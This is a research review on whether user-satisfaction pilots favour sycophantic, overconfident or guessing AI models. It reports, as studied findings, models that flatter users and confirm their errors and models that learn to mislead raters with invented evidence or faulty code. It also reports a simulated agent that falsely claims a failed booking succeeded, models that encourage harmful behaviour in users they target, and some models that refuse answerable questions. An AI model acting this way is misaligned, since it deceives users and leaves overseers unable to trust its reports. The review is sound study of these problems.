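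The experiment is better evidence about exaggerated sycophancy than about the level buyers are likely to encounter. When the experimenters sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, the ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average product, and the more sycophantic version was well above it. They did not test a less sycophantic version, but Naveed and Fain did, and found that ratings fell. The two experiments suggest that approval peaks somewhere near the level of agreement that current products already have, though this is a guess because they used different tasks and models. If it is right, a pilot would steer buyers away from assistants that flatter far more than their rivals, but also from those that flatter far less.

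Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, offer an explanation for why flattery sometimes backfires. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots adapted their position to the user's, and the other two kept presenting both pros and cons. Within each pair, one was full of praise and the other stuck to a neutral tone. Participants rated how authentic their chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale:

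| | Adapts to the user's view | Keeps a balanced view |
|---|---|---|
| Full of praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Participants found a complimentary chatbot less authentic when it agreed with them, but found one that gave no compliments more authentic when it agreed. A statistical analysis linked these differences to trust in the chatbot. Twenty-six people whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them wrote sceptical comments, and one compared it to "a 'yes man'". A participant whose chatbot had agreed in a neutral tone wrote, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars," and did not think it agreed because of its programming.

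The differences are small and the result is only just statistically significant ($p = 0.033$), so it needs repeating. It fits with *Invisible Saboteurs*, which reports that some students take an upbeat, agreeable manner in their everyday chatbots as a warning sign. Users can recognize gushing praise as flattery, but they can mistake plain agreement for independent confirmation. If this holds at work, a satisfaction pilot would be better at weeding out assistants that compliment everyone than assistants that calmly go along with a user's mistakes, and the second fault is more dangerous when there is a right answer.

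*Flattering to Deceive* (2024) tested factual sycophancy, in which a model gives an answer because it fits what the user seems to believe, even though the model can identify it as false. Among the 100 people in the experiment, those who used the sycophantic model relied on it only 58% of the time across the three parts of the task. Their self-reported trust fell by the end, while it rose in the comparison group. Evidently, people can come to trust and rely on a model less when it is factually sycophantic, but they have to notice something wrong first, and they often don't in more difficult work.

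### Factual and technical tasks

*Invisible Saboteurs* is the closest of these experiments to an office pilot, since participants used an assistant for a technical task and then filled in a survey about it. The researchers recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning and gave each two programs to fix, both with four planted errors. The students used a high-sycophancy chatbot for one program and a low-sycophancy chatbot for the other. They wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot.

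The high-sycophancy chatbot was designed to support whatever mistaken theory the student held, while the other tended to correct it. The researchers kept the two chatbots otherwise as similar as they could. Their accuracy did not differ significantly on test questions that contained no misconception, and they did about equally well on a general computer science exam. This experiment was better controlled than most of the others, but the chatbots still differed in both agreement and accuracy whenever a student was mistaken.

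With the low-sycophancy chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that fixing all four errors would have produced. With the high-sycophancy chatbot, they achieved 5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet they rated the two about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. When asked afterwards to compare the chatbots, 17 of the 24 students mentioned no difference related to sycophancy. Several had noticed that one session went worse and blamed themselves for asking poor questions.

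A pilot that used only those three questions would have found no clear difference between the two, and the organisation would have chosen on price or some other ground. With 24 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings, so it does not show that the students liked the two exactly equally. It did find a clear difference in the students' work.

The students' answers to some other survey questions did favour the better chatbot. They rated it higher for suggesting alternative ideas and keeping them engaged, and they were more likely to believe that their program had improved. They could check for improvement because their software could display how well the program was performing, whereas office workers seldom have such a measure for a briefing note.

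One student gave the low-sycophancy chatbot a low score for reliability because it insisted on a correct answer. The student believed that a program was not overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data so closely that it does badly on new data). The chatbot correctly replied that it was, but the student remained unconvinced and ignored the suggested fix. An anecdote cannot show how common this problem is, but adding more raters would not solve it, because a user who stays wrong will record a correct answer as an error.

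Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how an assistant can mislead people in this way without stating anything false. Their experiment adapted a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Suppose a user guesses "even numbers going up by two" and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. The example follows the actual rule, but it also fits the user's wrong guess.

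An example that a chatbot picks to match a user's wrong guess can look like strong evidence for that guess. Suppose the user guesses that the rule is even numbers going up by two, the correct rule is any three even numbers, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. Among the numbers up to 20, 8 sequences fit the guess and 1,000 fit the correct rule, if repeats are allowed. If the chatbot had picked at random from whichever sequences obeyed the rule, 8-10-12 would be 125 times as likely under the user's guess as under the correct rule. But the chatbot picked 8-10-12 to match the guess, so the example is no evidence that the guess is right.

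Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let $p(h \mid d_0)$ be the probability a user gives to hypothesis $h$ after the first example, $d_0$. The user states a guess $h^*$, drawn in proportion to those probabilities, and the chatbot replies with an example $d_1$ that fits the guess. The user then updates as if $d_1$ were independent evidence. Averaged over all the guesses users might state and all the examples they might get back, the new probability of $h$ is

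$$\sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \;\sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0) \;=\; p(h \mid d_0).$$

The last sum equals the denominator, so the two cancel, and what is left adds up to the probability the user started with. As a group, users get no closer to the truth, although each becomes surer of whatever they guessed. The users in the model reason correctly from a false assumption about where the examples came from, so the result doesn't depend on their being vain or looking for confirmation.

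In the experiment, 557 people went through three rounds with one of five chatbots. Among those who got number sequences chosen without regard to their guesses, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot with no special instructions about which sequences to offer. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic ones. Batista and Griffiths did not ask whether people liked their chatbots, so we can't tell from the study which would have scored highest in a satisfaction survey, but people who wrongly believe they have found the rule have no obvious reason to complain.

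In the group with the unrelated sequences, 16.1% dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses. The study does not establish why, and technical problems or impatience could have contributed. If frustration was the reason, people were most inclined to abandon the condition that taught them most, which would appear as low usage in a workplace pilot.

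### From the laboratory to a pilot

In randomised experiments on opinions and personal advice, with several thousand people in total, users rated assistants that sided with them higher than assistants that challenged them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, they also rated them higher than neutral assistants. Naveed and Fain also cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which preference data sometimes favoured answers that agreed with the user but were no more truthful. These effects are large enough to matter: on a scale from 0 to 100, the satisfaction gap between the objective and default versions was 16 points, and the quality gaps measured by Cheng and colleagues were between 8 and 15. In the earlier calculation, the agreeable System B needed only 3 points to overtake a rival that made six fewer errors per 100 answers, and 8 points would have been enough even if users had noticed every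 error.

Those figures probably overstate the differences a real shortlist would produce, because the experimenters built their chatbots to differ sharply in how much they agreed with users, and competing commercial products may be much more alike. Some of the gaps also include reactions to criticism or a curt tone, not just to agreement. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment under way at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that separates agreement from tone. The researchers are varying both what they call numerical sycophancy, in which a model bends its answer towards the user's belief, and verbal sycophancy, in which it flatters and reassures. They are studying economically important decisions, where objective facts matter more than in personal advice.

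None of these experiments found that users doing factual work rated a less accurate assistant higher because it agreed with them. The students in *Invisible Saboteurs* rated the worse assistant as highly as the better one, which could mean that they missed its errors, that they liked its agreement enough to make up for the errors they caught, or both. Either would make a pilot unreliable, but the claim that users give higher ratings for agreement on factual matters when accuracy is equal is still an inference from other settings. The participants were students and paid online volunteers. Staff who use an assistant for months and have to answer for the results might learn to distrust easy agreement.

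Much office work falls between personal advice and debugging a program. A manager who asks what an AI assistant thinks of a draft strategy, a job applicant or a colleague's complaint wants a judgement, often has a view already, and will not soon find out whether the answer was right. These requests are closer to the personal-advice experiments than to debugging. Agreement is therefore more likely to raise ratings in a pilot where staff mostly ask for opinions and feedback than in one where they mostly look things up.

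## Do people mistake confidence for accuracy?

People do mistake confidence for accuracy, particularly when they cannot check an answer themselves. Psychologists found this in people judging financial advisers and witnesses, and researchers later found it in experiments with people judging AI. Users rate answers lower for expressing doubt, but they don't seem to rate them higher for emphatic claims of certainty. An assistant can therefore get most of the benefit of sounding confident by stating everything without hedging, including its errors.

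### The confidence heuristic

The confidence heuristic is the assumption that a more confident source knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser estimated how likely several stocks were to go up. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and in all three the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. The advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisers were and, in the third experiment, how many correct predictions the students thought each had made.

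Suppose two advisers predict that the same ten stocks will rise, and six do. One adviser put each stock's chances at 60% and the other put them at 90%. Their picks were equally accurate, but a client who believed the more confident adviser would probably have bet too much money on the stocks.

Relying on confidence is reasonable without better evidence, because people who have checked something usually sound surer than people who haven't. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that once people learn how well a witness's confidence matches the facts, they stop relying on confidence alone and judge the witness by whether that confidence was justified.

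In an experiment reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), two witnesses gave 103 participants conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and the other with some uncertainty. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. The experimenters then revealed that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, participants now found the uncertain witness more credible.

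The confident witness lost the advantage only after the experimenters exposed an error. Users in a typical satisfaction pilot have to find errors themselves, so an overconfident assistant should keep its advantage if they find few. If they find many, it should end up with lower ratings than a more modest assistant that makes the same errors.

### Judging an AI by its manner

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a similar chatbot test with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each participant saw a screenshot of one answer, either right or wrong, to a question about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high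 or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%". The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was right.

On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, these participants rated correct answers 3.77 on average and wrong ones 3.62. They also rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. The label, which contained no information about correctness, changed perceived accuracy as much as correctness did. Both differences are small, and the small drop for wrong answers may be the more worrying result for a pilot.

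Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been right. Trust rose by 0.45 points among those who saw a correct answer and fell by 1.42 among those who saw a wrong one. It fell further, on average, after high-confidence signs than after low-confidence ones, and the researchers concluded that confident errors reduced trust the most. This fits the witness experiment, though the fall may have been larger partly because people who saw high-confidence signs started with more trust.

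*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similar imbalance in how confident people felt about their own decisions after an AI advised them. The AI's certainty explained more of the variation in their confidence than the correctness of its advice did (partial eta squared of .12 against .03), but certainty raised confidence by only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

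A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these can be a fairly good guide to which answers are right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) measured how much of this information reaches users. Participants read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

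The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by comparing their confidence in each. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, a perfect judge would always be more confident in the right one, and someone guessing would be more confident in it half the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, while participants reading the ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer 59% to 60% of the time. On the exam questions, participants also believed that the models were right much more often than they were.

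In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", less confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those that began "I am not sure". They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations. The long versions had a median of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest, which contained only the answer and a statement of confidence, had about 9. But the long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% on the same test with the long versions and 57% with the shortest, and the analysis favoured there being no real difference. In a pilot, an assistant could therefore seem more accurate than a rival just because its explanations are longer.

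The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these. But the result is about how people read explanations, and better models may make the remaining errors harder to spot.

### Raters penalise doubt

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone also makes people miss errors when they are looking for them. The researchers had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some texts assertive and others cautious. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 texts. The researchers carefully marked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

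The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than the default-style texts, although the researchers had found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons left out texts in which the model refused the task.

This is direct evidence for the mechanism in the earlier calculation, where the confident version of System B won because users noticed a smaller share of its errors. The crowdworkers were also explicitly checking for errors, which people in a satisfaction pilot usually aren't.

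A separate group rated the overall quality of the texts, and their ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run in either direction, since good writing may also seem more assertive. Earlier in the study, they estimated how much each kind of error lowered a text's overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

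In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched preference datasets for expressions of doubt and certainty, to test separately whether people dislike the first and like the second. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. When the researchers compared answers in pairs, people slightly preferred plain statements, with neither kind of expression, to statements with either one.

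A reward model trained on this kind of data produced a similar ranking. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, followed by various opening phrases. The model's average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for openings that expressed certainty and −1.86 for openings that expressed doubt.

Plain statements do well partly because people take them as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the beginning of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the AI or look up the answer later. People relied on the AI about 90% of the time, both when the answer expressed certainty and when it just began "The answer is". When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. An evaluator who searched a pilot's transcripts for boastful phrases would therefore miss most of the problem.

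An assistant's tone can still help someone who uses only that assistant judge its answers. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models from 2023 to express their confidence, answers worded with certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for those worded with doubt. A user of one of these models had reason to check the doubtful answers first. Tone is a much worse guide when comparing assistants, because one may hedge only when it is likely to be wrong while another never hedges.

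### How hedging affects users

Expressions of doubt can help people catch errors but also lower their opinion of the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants followed a puzzle game where one player, the Worker, placed pieces on another player's instructions. The Worker placed only 36% of the pieces correctly in games of this kind. Participants saw one of several kinds of message from the Worker and judged its latest move.

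| Worker's message | Wrong moves accepted | Perceived correctness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 78.3% | 77.6 |
| More detailed | 57.1% | 67.3 |
| Hedged | 36.4% | 56.1 |

Participants who read hedged messages accepted fewer than half as many wrong moves as those who read generic messages, and were better at telling right moves from wrong ones. But they rated the Worker's correctness more than 20 points lower. If a pilot had compared the two styles by asking users how accurate the Worker seemed, the generic messages would have scored higher.

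Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2024 with answers to search questions. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made users' own answers more accurate. They also made users less confident in the model's answers and less willing to act on them.

Other research suggests that users sometimes appreciate honesty about uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites Kim and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Xu and colleagues as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and accuracy. The claim about trust is hard to reconcile with the lower confidence that Kim and colleagues found. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes Xu and colleagues' result more narrowly, as higher trust at medium levels of uncertainty.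 An assistant may therefore seem thoughtful when it expresses a little doubt but incompetent when it expresses a lot.

Users may also need time to learn that an assistant's hedges are informative. Zhou and colleagues had another group play 50 rounds of a game in which an AI answered trivia questions, sounding certain when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong. After each round, players found out whether they had been right to rely on it. After about 20 rounds, they used its hedges almost perfectly to decide when to rely on it. Office workers rarely get such quick and reliable feedback, so they may finish a pilot without learning which assistant's hedges they can trust.

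### Guessing and refusing

Declining to answer is the most cautious response to a question, and users dislike it even more than a wrong answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, on topics such as health, law and finance. The AI gave equal numbers of correct and wrong answers and, depending on the group, refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, with or without a brief explanation. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

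Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with wrong ones and least satisfied with refusals. Correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than wrong ones. Unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale. When refusals were rare, explaining that the AI had found too little information, or conflicting information, raised the average to 1.9. The explanation made no significant difference when refusals were more frequent.

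Participants rated the wrong answers 0.82 points lower for accuracy than the correct ones, so they seem to have noticed at least some of the errors. They seem to have preferred a doubtful answer to none. However, they did not need the answers and had nothing to lose by accepting a wrong one. People who have to act on what an assistant tells them may appreciate a refusal more.

After all 18 questions, Nahar and colleagues asked participants how competent, trustworthy and useful the AI was overall, and whether they would use it again. The penalty for refusals disappeared in these overall ratings, which did not differ significantly between groups even though some had seen no refusals and others had seen four. The exception was people with a strong desire for definite answers, who rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher. Refusals may therefore lower an AI's score much more in a pilot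 that collects a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer than in one that relies on a survey at the end.

Nahar and colleagues cite a benchmark, OR-Bench, which found that model families vary substantially in how often they refuse harmless or answerable requests. Evaluators can measure the opposite tendency with a model's guessing rate, which is its wrong answers as a share of all the questions it either got wrong or declined to answer.

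The guessing rate leaves out every question that a model answered correctly, so it is not an overall error rate. A model that answers more questions correctly can guess more often on the rest and still make fewer errors in total. The rate also does not show whether a model presented its guesses as facts or as guesses.

To see how guessing could affect a pilot, suppose two assistants each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One has a guessing rate of 60%, so it gives 18 wrong answers and declines 12 questions. The other has a rate of 10%, so it gives 3 wrong answers and declines 27. Nahar and colleagues' results imply satisfaction ratings of roughly 3.75 for a correct answer, 3.0 for a wrong one and 1.2 for an unexplained refusal. With those ratings, the assistant that guesses more often would average 3.3 and the other 3.0.

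The guessing rates in this example are invented, and the example does not predict how staff would rate any particular product. Real assistants may have the right answer to more or fewer questions, may explain their refusals, and can often search documents when used in an office. The cautious assistant in the example also refuses more often than any AI in Nahar and colleagues' experiment did. No study described here had staff rate a confident, less accurate assistant against a cautious, more accurate one over weeks of ordinary work.

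### When hedging deserves a low rating

Users are sometimes right to give an assistant a lower rating for being cautious. Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier test in which one version of the Llama 3.1 model had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions it should have been able to answer. An assistant could avoid guessing entirely by refusing every question. Adding "please verify this information" to every reply is not much better, because users still can't tell which replies to check.

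Calibration is the quality to look for, rather than timidity. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit of calibration by reanalysing only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people judged accuracy more realistically and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own final answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer and had nobody to ask. Someone at work who learns that an answer is doubtful, however, can open the original document or call a colleague.

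Warnings about uncertainty can fail if they take the wrong form. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. In the puzzle experiment, the main hedged version improved people's ability to tell right moves from wrong ones, but an exploratory version that hedged when a measure of the model's uncertainty passed a threshold did not improve it in the same way. Evaluators therefore need to test whether an assistant hedges on its weaker answers, rather than only count how often it hedges.

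The harm from misplaced certainty may also last longer than the harm from misplaced doubt. In two further versions of the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues made the AI's tone misleading on five of the first 20 questions and reliable after that. When the AI had sounded doubtful about correct answers, players made the right decision 66% of the time in the early rounds and 98% of the time later. When it had sounded certain about wrong answers, they started higher, at 76%, but reached only 86% later, even with feedback after every question. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers excluded the lowest scorers, so the exact figures are uncertain. If the pattern holds at work, a short pilot would reveal most of the harm from an assistant that hedges too much, but less of the harm from one that hedges too little.

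## What happens when models are trained or released on user approval?

Models trained on approval usually become better liked, but they can also become more sycophantic or misleading. The size of this effect depends on who gives the approval and what they can check. Releasing models because users approve of them carries a similar risk. In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of its GPT-4o model partly on users' ratings and tested it on users, who liked it. The company withdrew it within days of its release because it was too flattering.

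Developers collect approval from paid annotators and ordinary users. Annotators compare answers, often to questions somebody else asked. Users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or vote between two answers to their own question. Staff in a workplace pilot are more like ordinary users.

### What preference data rewards

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs that people prefer answers that agree with them in a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model that used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not seen, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

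All else being equal, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. This match was consistently one of the best predictors of people's preferences, but its effect was small, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a sycophantic answer, which persuasively defended the misconception, above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions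 got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers could not look anything up.

Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so human approval cannot be the only cause.

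Newer reward models have the same weakness to varying degrees. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user stated a false belief and used several public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. Agreeing answers got the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to select answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a reward model that had identified the right answer switched to a wrong one because the user suggested it. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the more robust models, did so on 11.7% of the questions in one test set and 51.0% in another.

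Shapira and colleagues also worked out when people's preferences will produce a reward model that favours agreement. Pair each agreeing answer with each correcting one, let $P$ be the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer in a pair, and calculate

$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, it scores agreement higher on average only when $B$ is positive, which a majority in favour of agreement does not guarantee. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the correction is exceptionally clear. People then choose agreement 54% of the time, so agreement would win in a pilot that simply counted votes. But $B$ is about −0.09, so the reward model scores correction higher on average.

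The most thorough re-examination of preference data, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people's taste for agreement is weaker than Sharma and colleagues' result is often taken to imply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, in three datasets including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. They then took the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred and subtracted the share in which the less agreeable one was.

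| Dataset | Who chose between the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors, voting on replies to their own prompts | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

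The overall gaps are small, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the dataset from the earlier study, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims, so much of the apparent preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model rewarded in training for agreeing with correct users may still learn to agree with users in general.

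The 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena is the most worrying figure for pilots, because Chatbot Arena's voters, like staff in a pilot, rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that such raters would favour agreement most strongly, since they often share the misconception in the prompt. The data only partly support this conjecture, because the overall gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena, and the three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions.

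### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes a model right more often or only more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge whether the results were correct. The judges had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

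After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the story task and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. The judges also missed more errors. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence from the stories, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests the judges wrote.

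Later work cast serious doubt on the story results. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, published in the blog track of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, re-examined the original study's code. That code had cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model was not given the stories at all. When a model cannot find the answer and the reward model cannot check it, the model can earn little reward except by sounding persuasive.

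The critics reran one version of the story task with the full stories and a newer model that could read them, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human judging or rerun the other two experiments. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut off, so its result is in doubt but not refuted. The critics accept that training on user feedback has led real products to mislead people.

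The corrected result is good news for pilots in which users can check an answer against its source. The faulty version is closer to a pilot in which users rate summaries of reports they have not read, although a workplace assistant will normally have been given the whole report.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating of 5, a 48% increase on the baseline. In a marketplace test, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). The increase in weasel words is a little surprising, since Zhou and colleagues had found that people mark down expressions of doubt. Perhaps raters dislike admissions of ignorance but don't mind vagueness.

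### Training on users' own ratings

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free for developers to collect, so training on them is tempting. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated how this could go wrong. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

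In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, or to carry on as if it had not tried to book anything. Staff who rate an AI agent on its own report of its work are in much the same position as these users.

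In another scenario, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. When only 2% of users rewarded that encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details about their personality and encouraged them, while still giving the others sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little change. An average satisfaction score would not have revealed the problem either, because the harmed users were few and gave good ratings.

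Williams and colleagues chose situations in which bad behaviour would be rewarded, and used no ratings from real people. Evidence from real users is less dramatic but suggests the same problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for chatting in character on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict when users would give a thumbs-up, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

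Users often pressed the button at the end of a conversation, when compliments and good wishes are common, so the predictor came to rate flattery highly. They also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and press it once they had a concrete answer. As a result, the predictor rated long answers above useful questions. Ratings in a pilot could easily penalise clarifying questions in the same way, even though these questions make an assistant less likely to answer the wrong question.

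Meta's team aimed to increase engagement rather than accuracy. In week-long A/B tests, which randomly assigned users to different versions, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. The exception, version 12, beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons scored by a reward model trained on user conversations, but in the live test one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The team decided to treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model was exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

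An earlier version of the chatbot scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model from the same family. On a broad test of knowledge, it scored 79.5%, compared with 83.6%. A model can therefore become more engaging over successive versions while remaining less accurate than an available alternative. These figures do not establish that the pursuit of engagement caused the lower scores, because training a model to play characters may weaken its mathematics regardless of what users think of it.

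### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The closest documented parallel to a satisfaction pilot is OpenAI's decision to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

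OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model to judge its behaviour, said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and decided to launch the update based on the results.

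OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The company therefore tested the model partly on a measure it had also used in training. A buyer can unknowingly make the same mistake by using satisfaction ratings to choose a product that the vendor trained on such ratings.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company narrowed many candidate versions to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, then compared these in an A/B test. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure of success at the company.

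The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote in its post that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. In both accounts, people who knew what to look for had doubts, but the users' response outweighed them.

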